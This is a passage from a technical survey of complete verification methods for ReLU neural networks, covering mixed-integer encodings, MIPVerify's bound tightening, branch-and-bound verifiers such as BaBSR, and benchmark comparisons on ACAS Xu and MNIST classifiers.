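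Lomuscio and Maganti tested small networks, many of which were controllers for standard balancing and swinging tasks. For a cart that balances a pole, Gurobi took 0.04 seconds to find a state in which the controller pushed the cart the wrong way. The slowest query, on a controller with 232 ReLUs, took 47 seconds. They also tried a text classifier with 512 ReLUs, but they fixed all but 50 of its 1,000 inputs and asked for an output they knew was possible. This took 40 seconds, which is a poor guide to how long a proof would take.

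Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, used interval arithmetic to compute a separate M for each ReLU, and left out the binary variable wherever the interval showed that the ReLU was always active or always inactive. They wanted to find the smallest total change that could undermine a confident classification of any input, which is a harder problem than robustness around one image. With these constants and some other shortcuts, their solver ran about a hundred times faster than with plain encodings.

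Their M was still symmetric, so it had to cover the larger of −l and u, which can make the relaxation much looser. If z lies between −1 and 9, the triangle allows h to be at most 0.9 at z = 0. A symmetric M treats the bounds as l = −9 and u = 9, which raises that limit to 4.5. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, kept the two constants separate. According to Tjeng and colleagues, Fischetti and Jo found each bound by solving another MIP. This gives the best possible constants if it finishes, but the time can grow exponentially with the number of switches in the earlier layers. A user can stop the solver early and keep the best bound proved so far.

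### Tightening bounds only where it helps

MIPVerify, the tool by Tjeng and colleagues, computes tight bounds only where they could change the encoding. For each ReLU, it starts with interval arithmetic and stops if the bounds show that the ReLU is always active or always inactive. Otherwise, it tightens the bounds by solving LPs over the relaxed earlier layers, and stops if one of the LPs shows this. It never needs an LP in the first hidden layer, because the inputs vary independently and the interval bounds are therefore exact.

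MIPVerify also computes its bounds only for images close to the one under test, whereas earlier MIP verifiers computed them for every possible image. The older tools had no public code, so Tjeng and colleagues estimated the value of each idea by removing it from MIPVerify. They used an MNIST handwritten-digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and let each pixel change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Times are average seconds per image.

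| Version | Finding bounds | Solving the MIP | Total | Nodes searched | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete MIPVerify | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.9 | 0% |
| LP bounds for every ReLU, without trying intervals first | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Bounds valid for all images | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 650 | 0.47% |
| Symmetric constants | 4,465 | 133 | 4,598 | 1,279 | 3.00% |

(The third row leaves out about an hour of computing that the tool does once and reuses for every image.)

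Trying intervals first only halves the time. Using symmetric constants multiplies the time by about 1,300, and nearly all of the increase is time spent finding bounds. This is probably because the LPs for each layer rely on the relaxed ReLUs before it, so loose relaxations in early layers also loosen the bounds in later ones.

Bunel and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the ACAS Xu properties and found a different order of importance. Gurobi ran much slower with interval bounds than with bounds from Planet's relaxation, while symmetric constants slowed it less. The two experiments are compatible because Bunel and colleagues computed good bounds first and made the constants symmetric only in the final program, so the looseness did not build up from layer to layer. Interval arithmetic also loses precision at each of the six hidden layers in the ACAS Xu networks, whereas it gives the best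 possible constants on the toy network, which has only one hidden layer.

### What MIPVerify could settle

For an image classifier, the adversarial error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either as given or after some allowed change. Attacks give a lower limit on this share, and proofs give an upper limit. Tjeng and colleagues narrowed the range between these limits for every network they tested, with 20 minutes per image on an eight-processor machine. In the table, δ is the largest allowed change to a pixel.

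| Network | δ | ReLUs | Unstable (average) | Earlier range | MIPVerify's range | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, trained for provability | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 4.11–5.82% | exactly 4.38% | 3.5 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, trained for provability | 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 2.62–4.45% | 2.73–2.74% | 46 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, trained on attacks | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 4.10% or more | 4.21–7.21% | 136 |
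| MNIST, one hidden layer, trained for provability by another method | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 11.51–34.77% | 14.36–30.81% | 312 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, trained for provability | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 76.52–78.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 15 |

These results date from the early years of the field. The first row was the first exact figure of its kind for an MNIST classifier, and the last network was several orders of magnitude larger than any that a complete verifier had handled before. Size was again a poor guide to difficulty, since the smallest network took the longest to verify. The first and third networks have the same layout, but the one trained on attacks took almost 40 times as long.

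Unstable ReLUs explain only part of the difference in solve time, since the CIFAR-10 network had the most and was still fast. MIPVerify could rule out about seven of the nine wrong labels on that network from the bounds alone, but none on the slowest network. The CIFAR-10 network also misclassifies 73% of the unperturbed test images, so only about a quarter of them needed a real search.

Most images required little MIP search. For the first network in the table, the solver settled more than 95% of the images without branching on any switch. Much of MIPVerify's success was therefore due to its bounds and to networks whose training had made good bounds easy to find. On the slowest network, where the solver often searched thousands of nodes, it timed out on 16% of the images. An earlier incomplete method had already proved 372 of those images robust.

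Changing that network probably helped more than any change to the solver would have. Tjeng and colleagues set to zero the smallest 80% of the weights in its first layer and the smallest 25% in its second. The ordinary test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while timeouts fell from 16% to 3% and the average time fell from 312 to 70 seconds.

The complete search found failures that attacks had missed. On a version of the small convolutional network tested at δ = 0.4, projected gradient descent gave an adversarial error of 39.22%, while the exact figure was 48.98%, so the attack missed a fifth of the vulnerable images.

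Tjeng and colleagues also report that MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change to an image of a digit that would make the network classify it as a chosen wrong digit. The networks had only two or three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs. The Reluplex times came from another group's paper, so hardware differences may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

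### Stronger inequalities for each ReLU

Planet's triangle relaxation uses only the bounds on a ReLU's summed input z, while Anderson and colleagues also use the bounds on each input that makes up z.

In the toy example, the ReLU a has input 0 at the corner x1 = 2, x2 = −2, so a = 0. The triangle nevertheless allows a = 2 there, because its upper bound on a depends only on the sum x1 + x2. With n inputs in the same range, the error at a corner where the inputs alternate between 2 and −2 is n.

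Two more inequalities remove the error:

a ≤ x1 + 2 and a ≤ x2 + 2.

Both inequalities are valid. If a is active, it equals x1 + x2, and neither input exceeds 2. If a is inactive, it equals 0, and neither input is below −2. At the corner (2, −2), the second inequality gives a ≤ 0, which matches the true value of a. The corresponding inequalities for b are b ≤ 2 − x1 and b ≤ 2 − x2. Adding a ≤ x1 + 2 to b ≤ 2 − x1 gives a + b ≤ 4, so y ≥ −4. With these inequalities, the solver can prove the toy property at the root even if M = 10.

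In general there is one inequality for every subset I of a ReLU's inputs. For positive weights wᵢ, a bias v and inputs xᵢ between Lᵢ and Uᵢ, it reads

h ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − p)) + (v + Σ wᵢUᵢ)p,

where the first sum runs over the inputs in I and the second over the rest. (For a negative weight, Lᵢ and Uᵢ change places.) The two upper limits of the big-M encoding are the cases where I contains every input or none. Anderson and colleagues proved that the full set gives the tightest possible relaxation of a single ReLU and its switch, and that none of the inequalities is redundant.

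A ReLU with n inputs has 2ⁿ of these inequalities. That is 65,536 for a ReLU connected to a 4 × 4 patch of an image, and about 10²³⁶ for one connected to all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. No solver could store that many, but it needs only those that its current solution violates. To find the most violated one, the solver compares each input with a threshold, which is Lᵢ(1 − p) + Uᵢp for a positive weight, and puts the input into I if it lies below. At the toy corner, with p = ½, both thresholds are 0. Only x2 falls below, which selects a ≤ x2 + 2. The time this search takes is proportional to n, so the solver can add these inequalities as cutting planes while it runs.

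An older formulation is equally tight and avoids the exponential list by giving every ReLU its own copy of its inputs, but this makes the program much larger. Anderson and colleagues compared the options on the 692-ReLU digit classifier and on a second network with the same layout, trained with a penalty on large weights. The penalty raised the share of stable ReLUs from 28% to 73%. Times are geometric means in seconds over 100 problems per network.

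| Formulation | Standard training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M, no cutting planes | 1,800 (all timed out) | 1,646 |
| Big-M, default Gurobi | 1,233 | 435 |
| Copied inputs | 890 | 1,120 |
| Big-M with the new inequalities | 174 | 9 |

The new inequalities made Gurobi 7 times faster on the first network and 47 times faster on the second, even though its own cutting planes were switched off. The experiment covers only one small architecture, and Anderson and colleagues measured the time to find the exact optimum, which is more than a verifier needs. Their proof of tightness applies to only one ReLU at a time, so when several ReLUs share inputs, the combined relaxation can still be loose and the solver still has to branch.

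## How does branch-and-bound work, and in what sense does it include the other two?

A MIP solver chooses its branches by general rules that ignore the structure of the network. Bunel and colleagues asked how much better a search written specifically for neural networks could do. They built theirs on branch-and-bound, which Land and Doig introduced for integer programs in 1960 and which MIP solvers still use. They also argued that Reluplex and Planet were already special cases of branch-and-bound, a claim first made in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017).

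### The loop

Branch-and-bound keeps a list of open subproblems, which are the nodes of its search tree. At the start, the list contains only the original problem. With the property in canonical form, so that the claim is y > 0, the verifier repeats these steps:

1. Pick a subproblem from the list.
2. Split it into smaller subproblems that together cover it.
3. Compute a lower bound on y for each part, and run the network on at least one input from it.
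4. If one of these inputs gives y ≤ 0, stop, because it is a counterexample.
5. Discard every part whose lower bound is above zero, and put the others on the list. If the list is empty, the property holds.

The general algorithm finds the minimum of y. It discards any subproblem whose lower bound exceeds the smallest value of y found so far, and stops when that value and the smallest lower bound on the list differ by less than a tolerance ε. A verifier needs only the sign of the minimum, so it can compare every bound with zero from the beginning.

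Implementing this outline requires three choices. The first is the search strategy, which determines which subproblem comes next. Bunel and colleagues always take the one with the smallest lower bound, where a counterexample seems most likely. This can save a lot of time if the property is violated. If the property holds, the verifier has to close every subproblem, so the order doesn't change the number of nodes, provided that each split depends only on the subproblem itself.

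The branching rule determines how to split a subproblem. A good rule keeps the total bounding time low, and *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) notes that the number of subproblems often approximates this time well. The bounding method determines how tight each lower bound is and how long it takes to compute. A slower method can still reduce the total time if its bounds close subproblems early.

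### The toy network, box by box

A simple verifier can solve the running example by halving the range of one input at a time and using only interval arithmetic for its bounds. The claim is y > −5, so a box closes when the lower bound on y over that box is above −5.

| Box | Range of x1 + x2 | Range of a | Range of b | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | −4 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | −8 |
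| x1 ≥ 0 | −2 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 2 | −6 |
| x1 ≤ 0 | −4 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 4 | −6 |
| x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 0 | −4 |
| x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | −2 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | −4 |
| x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≥ 0 | −2 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | −4 |
| x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | −4 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 4 | −4 |

After three splits, all four remaining boxes have y ≥ −4, which proves the property without an LP. Interval arithmetic still treats a and b separately, but in these smaller boxes they can't both be large.

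For the false claim y > −3, the verifier could test the midpoint of each box. In the box where both inputs lie between 1 and 2, the midpoint (1.5, 1.5) gives y = −3, which is a counterexample, so the search ends.

The claim y > −4 is also false, but it is harder to refute because it fails only at the corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2). However small the box around (2, 2) becomes, its lower bound stays at −4 and the output at its midpoint stays slightly above −4, so this version of the search would never finish. A tolerance ε would stop the search without settling the claim. Solving an LP would settle it, because both ReLUs are stable in the box where x1 and x2 are positive, and the LP's solution there is the corner (2, 2).

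### Splitting inputs or splitting ReLUs

Splitting the input box produces smaller boxes, so any bounding method that works on the original box also works on the parts. The narrower input range can tighten the bounds in every layer. Input splitting also suits networks with other activation functions, such as sigmoid and tanh. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) points out that splitting on the activations of those networks does not give a complete verifier, because the pieces are still nonlinear.

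The error of interval arithmetic shrinks as the boxes get smaller. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), which introduced the verifier ReluVal, proves that cutting every input range into N equal parts divides the upper limit on this error by N. With d inputs, however, this produces Nᵈ boxes. Halving every range gives 32 boxes for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, and about 10²³⁶ for an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels.

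Splitting a single input also narrows the range by a smaller fraction when there are many inputs. On the toy network, halving the range of x1 reduced the width of the range of x1 + x2 from 8 to 6, or by a quarter. For a sum of five equally weighted inputs with equal ranges, the reduction would be a tenth, and for 784 it would be less than a thousandth.

A ReLU split, as used in Reluplex and Planet, removes the relaxation error at one unstable ReLU, regardless of the number of inputs. Unlike halving input boxes, splitting on ReLUs is also guaranteed to terminate, because the network has a finite number of them.

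But the parts are no longer boxes, and interval arithmetic can't make full use of the new constraints. With both toy ReLUs active, interval arithmetic still gives y ≥ −8 on the original box, so ReLU splitting with these bounds would never prove the property. An LP includes the constraints x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and −x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and finds the correct value, y = 0. The verifier must also detect subproblems that contain no inputs, which an input split never creates.

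Input splitting therefore suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, while ReLU splitting suits image classifiers. In *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) argue for ReLU splitting on convolutional networks with around a thousand neurons. A verifier can also use either kind of split at each step, as Lu and Kumar (2019) note in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*.

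### Where the earlier tools fit

The table describes five earlier approaches by their search strategy, branching rule and bounding method. The last column shows how each looks for a counterexample. Bunel and colleagues treat this step as part of bounding because every tested input gives an upper bound on the minimum.

| Tool | Next subproblem | Split | Lower bound or equivalent | Search for a counterexample |
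|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | No stated priority | A ReLU that has needed five repairs | LP constraints with h ≤ u, plus bounds tightened during the search | Repairs ReLUs one at a time |
| Planet | Order set by the SAT solver | A phase chosen by the SAT solver's general rules | LP with the triangle relaxation | Completes the phase choices |
| MIP solver | Solver's general rules | A 0-or-1 switch chosen by general rules | LP with the triangle relaxation, plus cutting planes | LP solutions and heuristics such as rounding |
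| ReluVal | No stated priority | The input with the largest estimated effect on the output | Symbolic intervals | Tests the midpoint of each box |
| Neurify | No stated priority | The unstable ReLU with the largest output gradient | Symbolic linear bounds and an LP | Runs the network on the LP's solution |

ReluVal and Neurify fit this description easily. ReluVal carries each bound through the network as a linear expression in the inputs, which preserves dependencies on the inputs that ordinary intervals lose. When a ReLU is unstable, ReluVal replaces the expression with fixed numbers. On the whole toy box, this gives y ≥ −8 again. To choose an input to split, ReluVal multiplies the width of each input's range by the largest possible size of the output's gradient with respect to that input. If the gradient with respect to an input has the same sign throughout a box, ReluVal needs to consider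 only the two ends of that input's range. For example, in the toy box where x1 and x2 are both positive, y falls as either input rises, so its minimum is at (2, 2).

Neurify, which Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, keeps an expression even at an unstable ReLU. It uses two parallel lines:

u·z/(u − l) ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line is the sloping side of Planet's triangle, so on the toy network the terms in x1 and x2 cancel, as they did for Planet, and y ≥ −4 at the root. Neurify uses both symbolic bounds and an LP solver, although Bunel and colleagues describe it as using the solver instead of the bounds. Wang and colleagues derive the symbolic bounds first and then give them to the solver along with the constraints from each ReLU split.

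SMT tools check whether a counterexample exists rather than computing a minimum. Adding the condition y ≤ 0 to any relaxation of a subproblem gives constraints that have no solution exactly when the minimum of y over the relaxation is above zero. An SMT tool that finds these constraints contradictory therefore discards the subproblem for the same reason as branch-and-bound.

### Five new combinations

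In this form, the methods have interchangeable parts. The 2017 paper introduced three combinations, two of them named BaB-input and BaB-relusplit. The 2020 version renamed these two BaB and reluBaB and added BaBSR and BaBSRL for larger networks. All five take the subproblem with the smallest lower bound first and use an LP with Planet's triangle for the lower bound on y.

| Variant | Split | Bounds on the inputs of the hidden ReLUs | Inputs tested |
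|---|---|---|---|
| BaB | The input with the widest range, halved | LPs | Random samples |
| BaBSB | The input whose split gives the best estimated bound | LPs | Random samples |
| reluBaB | The first unstable ReLU in the earliest layer that has one | LPs | Random samples |
| BaBSR | The ReLU with the highest score | Intervals or fast dual bounds, whichever is tighter | The LP's solution |
| BaBSRL | The ReLU with the highest score | LPs for one layer, and the BaBSR method for the others | The LP's solution |

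BaB uses the simplest rule, which is to split the input with the widest range, but that input may have little effect on y. For each input, BaBSB estimates a lower bound on y for the two halves that a split would create. It keeps the lower of the two estimates, since the verifier has to prove the property on both halves, and then splits the input for which this number is highest. For 784 pixels, that means 1,568 estimates before every split, so the rule suits only networks with few inputs.

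reluBaB shows what Planet's relaxation can do when the verifier keeps it up to date. Planet solves LPs for its intermediate bounds only before the search, whereas reluBaB solves new ones at every node, so each split can shrink the triangles in later layers. When Bunel and colleagues repeatedly shrank a box around a network's minimum, rebuilding the relaxation gave much better lower bounds than changing only the input limits, especially for the deeper ACAS Xu network. But finding a lower and an upper bound for all 300 ReLUs in that network can take 600 LPs per node.

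BaBSR still solves one LP for y, but it updates the other bounds without LPs, which makes each node faster to process and the intermediate bounds looser. BaBSRL is a compromise that uses LPs to update intermediate bounds only in the layer immediately before the ReLU it has split.

### How BaBSR scores every ReLU at once

The fast bounds in BaBSB and BaBSR come from *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) and rely on LP duality. Every minimisation LP has a companion maximisation problem, the dual, and any feasible solution to the dual gives a lower bound on the original minimum. Wong and Kolter construct one such solution directly, without searching for the best one.

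The calculation starts at the output, with y as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values. At each unstable ReLU, it replaces h with one of the two parallel lines that Neurify uses. It uses the upper line if h has a negative weight, because a large h then lowers y, and the lower line if the weight is positive. This turns y's bound into a weighted sum of the previous layer's values. The process continues back to the inputs, where the minimum over the box is easy to find. The work is similar to one gradient calculation in training.

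BaBSR uses the numbers from this backward pass to estimate how much each ReLU split would raise the bound. For a ReLU with input bounds l < 0 < u and bias v, let r = u/(u − l), the slope of the two lines. Let g be the amount by which the bound on y falls when h rises by 1. The score is

s = | −r·l·max(g, 0) + min(r·g·v, (r − 1)·g·v) |.

The first term measures how much the relaxation loosens the bound. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the upper line is at −r·l. If g is positive, this gap lowers the bound by −r·l·g, and a split removes it. The second term estimates the effect of the bias. Splitting changes the slope from r to 0 in the inactive branch and to 1 in the active branch, which changes the bias's contribution by r·g·v and (r − 1)·g·v respectively. BaBSR uses the worse of these changes. Because of the absolute value, a large negative total also gives a high score.

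For each toy ReLU, l = −4, u = 4, g = 1 and v = 0, so r = ½ and the score is 2. Splitting either one doesn't actually improve the bound, because the fast bound at the root is already −4, the true minimum. If the verifier fixes ReLU a as inactive, the gap of 2 disappears, but the terms in x1 and x2 no longer cancel. The bound becomes y ≥ (x1 + x2)/2 − 2, which is again −4 at the corner (−2, −2).

The score does not capture this because it leaves out a split's effect on earlier layers. Including that effect would take up to two more backward passes for every ReLU, whereas BaBSR gets all its scores from a single pass. Bunel and colleagues found that the terms they kept usually dominate when the weights and biases in each layer are of similar size.

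The score also treats ReLUs as independent. To examine cases where they aren't, Bunel and colleagues built the TwinStream networks, which contain two identical copies of a smaller network and subtract one output from the other. Fixing a ReLU in one copy should also fix the matching ReLU in the other, but the score counts only the direct effect of fixing the first. BaBSRL is better suited to such networks because its LPs can capture some of these dependencies.

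BaBSR needs two further rules for convolutional networks. It avoids splitting ReLUs in large, sparse layers until the scores elsewhere are small, because those splits rarely improve the overall bound. When all the scores are close to zero, they are no longer useful, so the verifier can choose at random, preferring layers that are not large and sparse. Later work has tried to improve on hand-written scores. Lu and Kumar trained a neural network to choose the splits, while De Palma and colleagues combined a score that is quick to compute with fast dual bounds, which avoids the long training that a learned rule requires.

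### Are the SMT tools really special cases?

The comparison is accurate for splitting and relaxation, and SMT researchers now use the same terms. Elsaleh and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the Reluplex paper, list Reluplex and its successor Marabou among branch-and-bound verifiers.

But the loop is so general that almost any method that divides a problem and discards parts of it would count as branch-and-bound. A stricter test is whether the search strategy, branching rule and bounding method can be changed independently.

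In Reluplex, the parts of branch-and-bound can't be replaced independently. Bunel and colleagues treat ReLU repair as a heuristic search for a counterexample, comparable to testing random inputs, but repair also determines which ReLU to split, and the simplex steps that go with it supply the equations for tighter bounds. Replacing repair with random sampling would therefore require a new branching rule and remove some opportunities to tighten bounds.

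Clause learning is a larger omission from Bunel and colleagues' algorithm, although they mention that both SMT tools use conflict analysis for further pruning. In the basic loop, a verifier closes a subproblem using that subproblem's own bound. With a learned clause, it can also use a contradiction found elsewhere in the tree. The order of the search then matters even when the property holds, because a clause found early can save work in many later branches.

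Elsaleh and colleagues add clause learning to the branch-and-bound loop. The verifier first computes bounds for a node as usual. If these don't settle it, a SAT solver checks the known ReLU phases against the stored clauses. The solver may find a contradiction and close the node, or it may deduce the phases of other ReLUs, which gives the verifier tighter constraints. The verifier splits again only after this check. Whenever the bounds close a node, the verifier stores the responsible combination of phases as a new clause. The researchers present this as an addition to any branch-and-bound verifier, so clause learning is compatible with the framework but was not part of the original version.

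MIP solvers fit more easily because branch-and-bound is already their basic method. Cutting planes can count as part of the bounding method because they tighten the relaxation. They fit imperfectly when a cut found at one node is valid throughout the tree, because the solver can then reuse it at other nodes, much as Planet reuses a clause. Presolve falls outside the branch-and-bound loop because it rewrites the problem before the search begins.

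Other classifications are possible. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes ReluVal as a combination of search and reachability analysis, which computes the set of possible outputs. *When to Trust AI* (2023) calls Reluplex an SMT-based verifier and also gives it as an example of branch-and-bound. A tool can be both because "SMT" refers to how it organises its reasoning and "branch-and-bound" to how it divides the problem.

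### What "branch-and-bound beats SMT" can mean

If branch-and-bound includes SMT methods, it can't beat them as a family. A benchmark can only show that one combination of splits, bounds and software solved more instances than another. Such comparisons are useful when the combinations differ in few of these parts.

BaB and BaBSB can be compared cleanly because they differ only in how they choose the input to split. BaB and reluBaB are also fairly easy to compare, because they use the same bounding methods but differ in what they split.

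The comparison between reluBaB and Planet is less clear. Both tools split ReLUs and use the triangle relaxation, so Bunel and colleagues attribute the difference in their results to reluBaB's updated LP bounds, which Planet lacks. But Planet also learns clauses, which reluBaB does not, chooses its splits differently, and uses GLPK where reluBaB uses the faster Gurobi. If reluBaB wins, the cause could be its bounds, but it could also be its LP solver. A win would also show little about the value of clause learning, because the tools differ in their bounds too.

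Elsaleh and colleagues provide better evidence on that point. They used a technique from SMT solving, reusing conflicts, to speed up Marabou, a verifier that its developers describe as branch-and-bound.

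## What did the first direct comparisons find?

Katz and colleagues had tested Reluplex and Ehlers had tested Planet, each on their own problems and mostly against general-purpose solvers. It was therefore unclear how the two tools and a well-encoded MIP would compare on the same problems. Bunel and colleagues published the first such comparison in 2018 and extended it two years later with convolutional networks, new branch-and-bound variants and two outside tools, Neurify and ERAN.

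### The test conditions

Each tool ran on one core of an Intel i7-5930K, a desktop processor from 2014, with 20 GB of memory. The time limit was two hours per problem, or one hour for the two sets of convolutional networks, which together contain 2,200 problems. A tool that reported a violation had to supply a counterexample. If that input didn't break the property, the problem counted as unsolved, even when the property was false.

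The researchers used the public versions of Reluplex and Planet, which are written in C++ and solve their LPs with GLPK. The branch-and-bound variants are written in Python and use Gurobi, which is usually faster than GLPK. Because no MIP verifier had public code at the time, the researchers wrote one, called MIPplanet. It gives Gurobi the encoding that Tjeng and colleagues used, with bounds from Planet's relaxation, so its results do not apply directly to MIPVerify. The simplest baseline, BlackBox, gives Gurobi the unmodified ReLU equations and leaves the relaxation to the solver.

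The people running the test had therefore written most of the methods they compared, including the main baseline. Their work is easy to check, though, because Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *PLNN verification*, released the code for the first version of the comparison, with scripts for running the other solvers.

The 2020 paper covers six sets of problems:

| Set | Problems | Inputs | Network |
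|---|---|---|---|
| CollisionDetection | 500 | 6 | Ehlers's small collision predictor |
| ACAS Xu | 188 | 5 | Six layers of 50 ReLUs |
| Reduced robust MNIST | 1,200 | 784 | Convolutional, 1,226 ReLUs |
| Robust MNIST | 1,000 | 784 | Convolutional, 4,804 ReLUs |
| PCAMNIST | 27 | 5 to 784 | 2 to 7 layers of 10 to 100 units |
| TwinStream | 81 | 5, 10 or 25 | Two identical streams, each with 2, 4 or 5 layers |

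### Opposite rankings on two small networks

Ehlers produced the CollisionDetection problems with searches that close in on the point where the network's answer changes, so some of the properties hold or fail by a tiny margin. Because of this, and because the network is shallow, Bunel and colleagues treat the set mainly as a test of accuracy.

Most tools solved all 500 problems within about 10 seconds each, and Planet, Reluplex and MIPplanet were among the fastest. The exceptions were BlackBox, which returned several false counterexamples, and reluBaB, which was much slower than the rest. reluBaB computes its bounds the same way as BaB, which was not slow, so the extra time comes from splitting ReLUs instead of inputs. Halving the range of one of only six inputs tightens the bounds throughout the network, but reluBaB always splits the first unstable ReLU, which may have little influence on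 the output.

The ranking reversed on ACAS Xu. No tool gave a wrong answer, but most timed out on the hardest problems. Reluplex was the best of the existing methods, solving 149 of the 188 problems (79.26%) in two hours. BaBSB solved 185 (98.40%) in one hour, and it reached 149 in roughly a hundredth of the time Reluplex took.

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks has since become routine. MathWorks uses them as a worked example in its documentation for running α,β-CROWN from MATLAB.

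Planet did not solve any of the violated ACAS Xu properties. About a quarter of the properties are violated in the nearly identical set that the annual competition uses, so this weakness alone would have lost Planet a large part of its score. Bunel and colleagues point out that Planet returns a counterexample only once it has fixed the phase of every ReLU, of which this network has 300, and that it has no quick search that could end the run earlier. In contrast, BaB, BaBSB and reluBaB test random inputs in every subproblem.

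Most of these counterexamples are probably not hard to find. SuperSimple's 2026 entry, with its gradient attack, found 38 of the 47 in the competition's set. So part of Planet's deficit comes from lacking such an attack, which anyone could have added as a first step. That part is weak evidence against searching over phases with a SAT solver.

### What the ACAS Xu comparisons isolate

Bunel and colleagues explain BaBSB's lead by comparing pairs of methods. The clearest result comes from BaB and BaBSB, which differ only in their branching rule. On a subset of 20 properties, BaBSB visited about a tenth as many nodes as BaB. The two methods spent a similar time on each node, so BaBSB's runs were shorter.

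This shows that BaBSB's rule is much better than splitting the widest input, which is about the simplest rule possible, but not that it is good compared with the many other rules in the optimisation literature. A reviewer of the 2018 paper by Bunel and colleagues raised this point and suggested trying a range of ready-made branching rules in SCIP, a MIP solver whose code researchers can modify. The 2020 version added rules for splitting ReLUs but did not include this comparison.

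BaB splits inputs and reluBaB splits ReLUs, both by naive rules, and they performed similarly on ACAS Xu. The kind of split therefore seems to matter little by itself on a network with five inputs. Bunel and colleagues saw an indirect advantage in splitting inputs because the resulting parts are still boxes, and BaBSB's rule depends on Wong and Kolter's fast bounds, which were designed for boxes. BaBSR later removed this advantage by using the same bounds to score ReLUs.

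In the third comparison, reluBaB did much better than Planet. The researchers credit reluBaB's updated bounds, although the two tools also differ in how they choose which ReLU to branch on, in their LP solvers and in their use of learned clauses.

The explanation also leaves out that reluBaB tests randomly sampled inputs and Planet does not. Some of reluBaB's lead must therefore come from violated properties, where it can finish without tighter bounds. A version of reluBaB that kept its original bounds throughout would have isolated the effect of rebuilding them, but neither paper includes one. The best support for the explanation is that rebuilding gave better bounds when the researchers shrank a box around a network's minimum, but this does not show how much of reluBaB's lead comes from rebuilding.

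### Convolutional image classifiers

The 2018 experiments used only small networks, and a reviewer asked how the approach would scale. The 2020 paper addresses this with two robust MNIST sets. The larger network has 4,804 ReLUs and the same layout as MIPVerify's small convolutional classifier, and it was trained with Wong and Kolter's method for making robustness easier to prove. Solving a single LP on it takes seconds, which leaves time for few splits. Bunel and colleagues therefore added a network with the same structure but only 1,226 ReLUs, on which an LP takes 0.17 seconds.

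Each problem paired a random test image with one of seven values of δ, the largest allowed change to a pixel. The values ran from 0.11 to 0.14 on the reduced network and from 0.14 to 0.175 on the larger one, which is more robust. Varying δ produces easy and hard problems on the same network. The values also go well beyond δ = 0.1, where Tjeng and colleagues could settle almost every image on a network of this layout without branching.

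Running every tool on all 2,200 problems would have taken too long, so the researchers first tested the tools on the problems that MIPplanet could solve within 100 seconds, with the same time limit. Planet, Reluplex, reluBaB and Neurify timed out on every one. BaBSB solved some, but far fewer than MIPplanet. Only BaBSR and ERAN did about as well as MIPplanet or better, and they went on to the full problem sets.

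BaBSB fails because its branching rule takes too long with 784 inputs, and reluBaB fails because it has to solve too many LPs. Finding a lower and an upper bound for each of 1,226 ReLUs takes up to 2,452 LPs. At 0.17 seconds each, that is at most about seven minutes, since LPs for the early layers are smaller. Even on the reduced network, reluBaB may therefore have run out of time before its first split. Bunel and colleagues take its failure as a warning that a verifier must balance the tightness of its bounds against the time needed to compute them.

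ERAN, the ETH Robustness Analyser, mainly computes incomplete proofs, but it has a complete mode that solves a MIP with its own relaxations and bounds. The full runs ranked the three finalists as follows:

| Method | Reduced network (1,226 ReLUs) | Larger network (4,804 ReLUs) |
|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | Well ahead on easy problems, slightly behind MIPplanet on the hardest | First throughout |
| MIPplanet | Slightly ahead on the hardest problems | Third |
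| ERAN | Third | Second |

The comparison between BaBSR and MIPplanet is fairer than most in the paper because both tools relied on Gurobi and used the same intermediate bounds. Despite its name, MIPplanet did not use Planet's bounds on these networks, because computing them would have required solving too many LPs. The two tools therefore differ mainly in how they search. MIPplanet uses a general MIP search, while BaBSR scores ReLUs by their effect on the output. A smaller difference is that MIPplanet encoded the maximum over the wrong labels with binary variables, while the other methods rewrote it as ReLUs, which the researchers had found to work better.

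Why did MIPplanet catch up on the reduced network? Bunel and colleagues suspect BaBSR's score, which is only a rough estimate of what a split will achieve. After many splits, they suggest, the estimates no longer reflect the real differences between the remaining choices. An hour is enough for about 21,000 LPs on the reduced network. On the larger one it is enough for fewer than 2,000, so the search would end before the score stopped being useful. (The paper gives the time per LP there as more than 2 seconds in one place and more than 5 in another.)

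This conjecture fits both results, but they could also arise because Gurobi spends time simplifying the program and adding cutting planes, which helps only if the search is long. Gurobi would then start slowly and overtake on the hardest problems of a small network. Two tests could have told these explanations apart, but the researchers report neither. One would compare BaBSR's scores with the improvements that its splits actually produced, early and late in the search. The other would allow ten times as long on the larger network.

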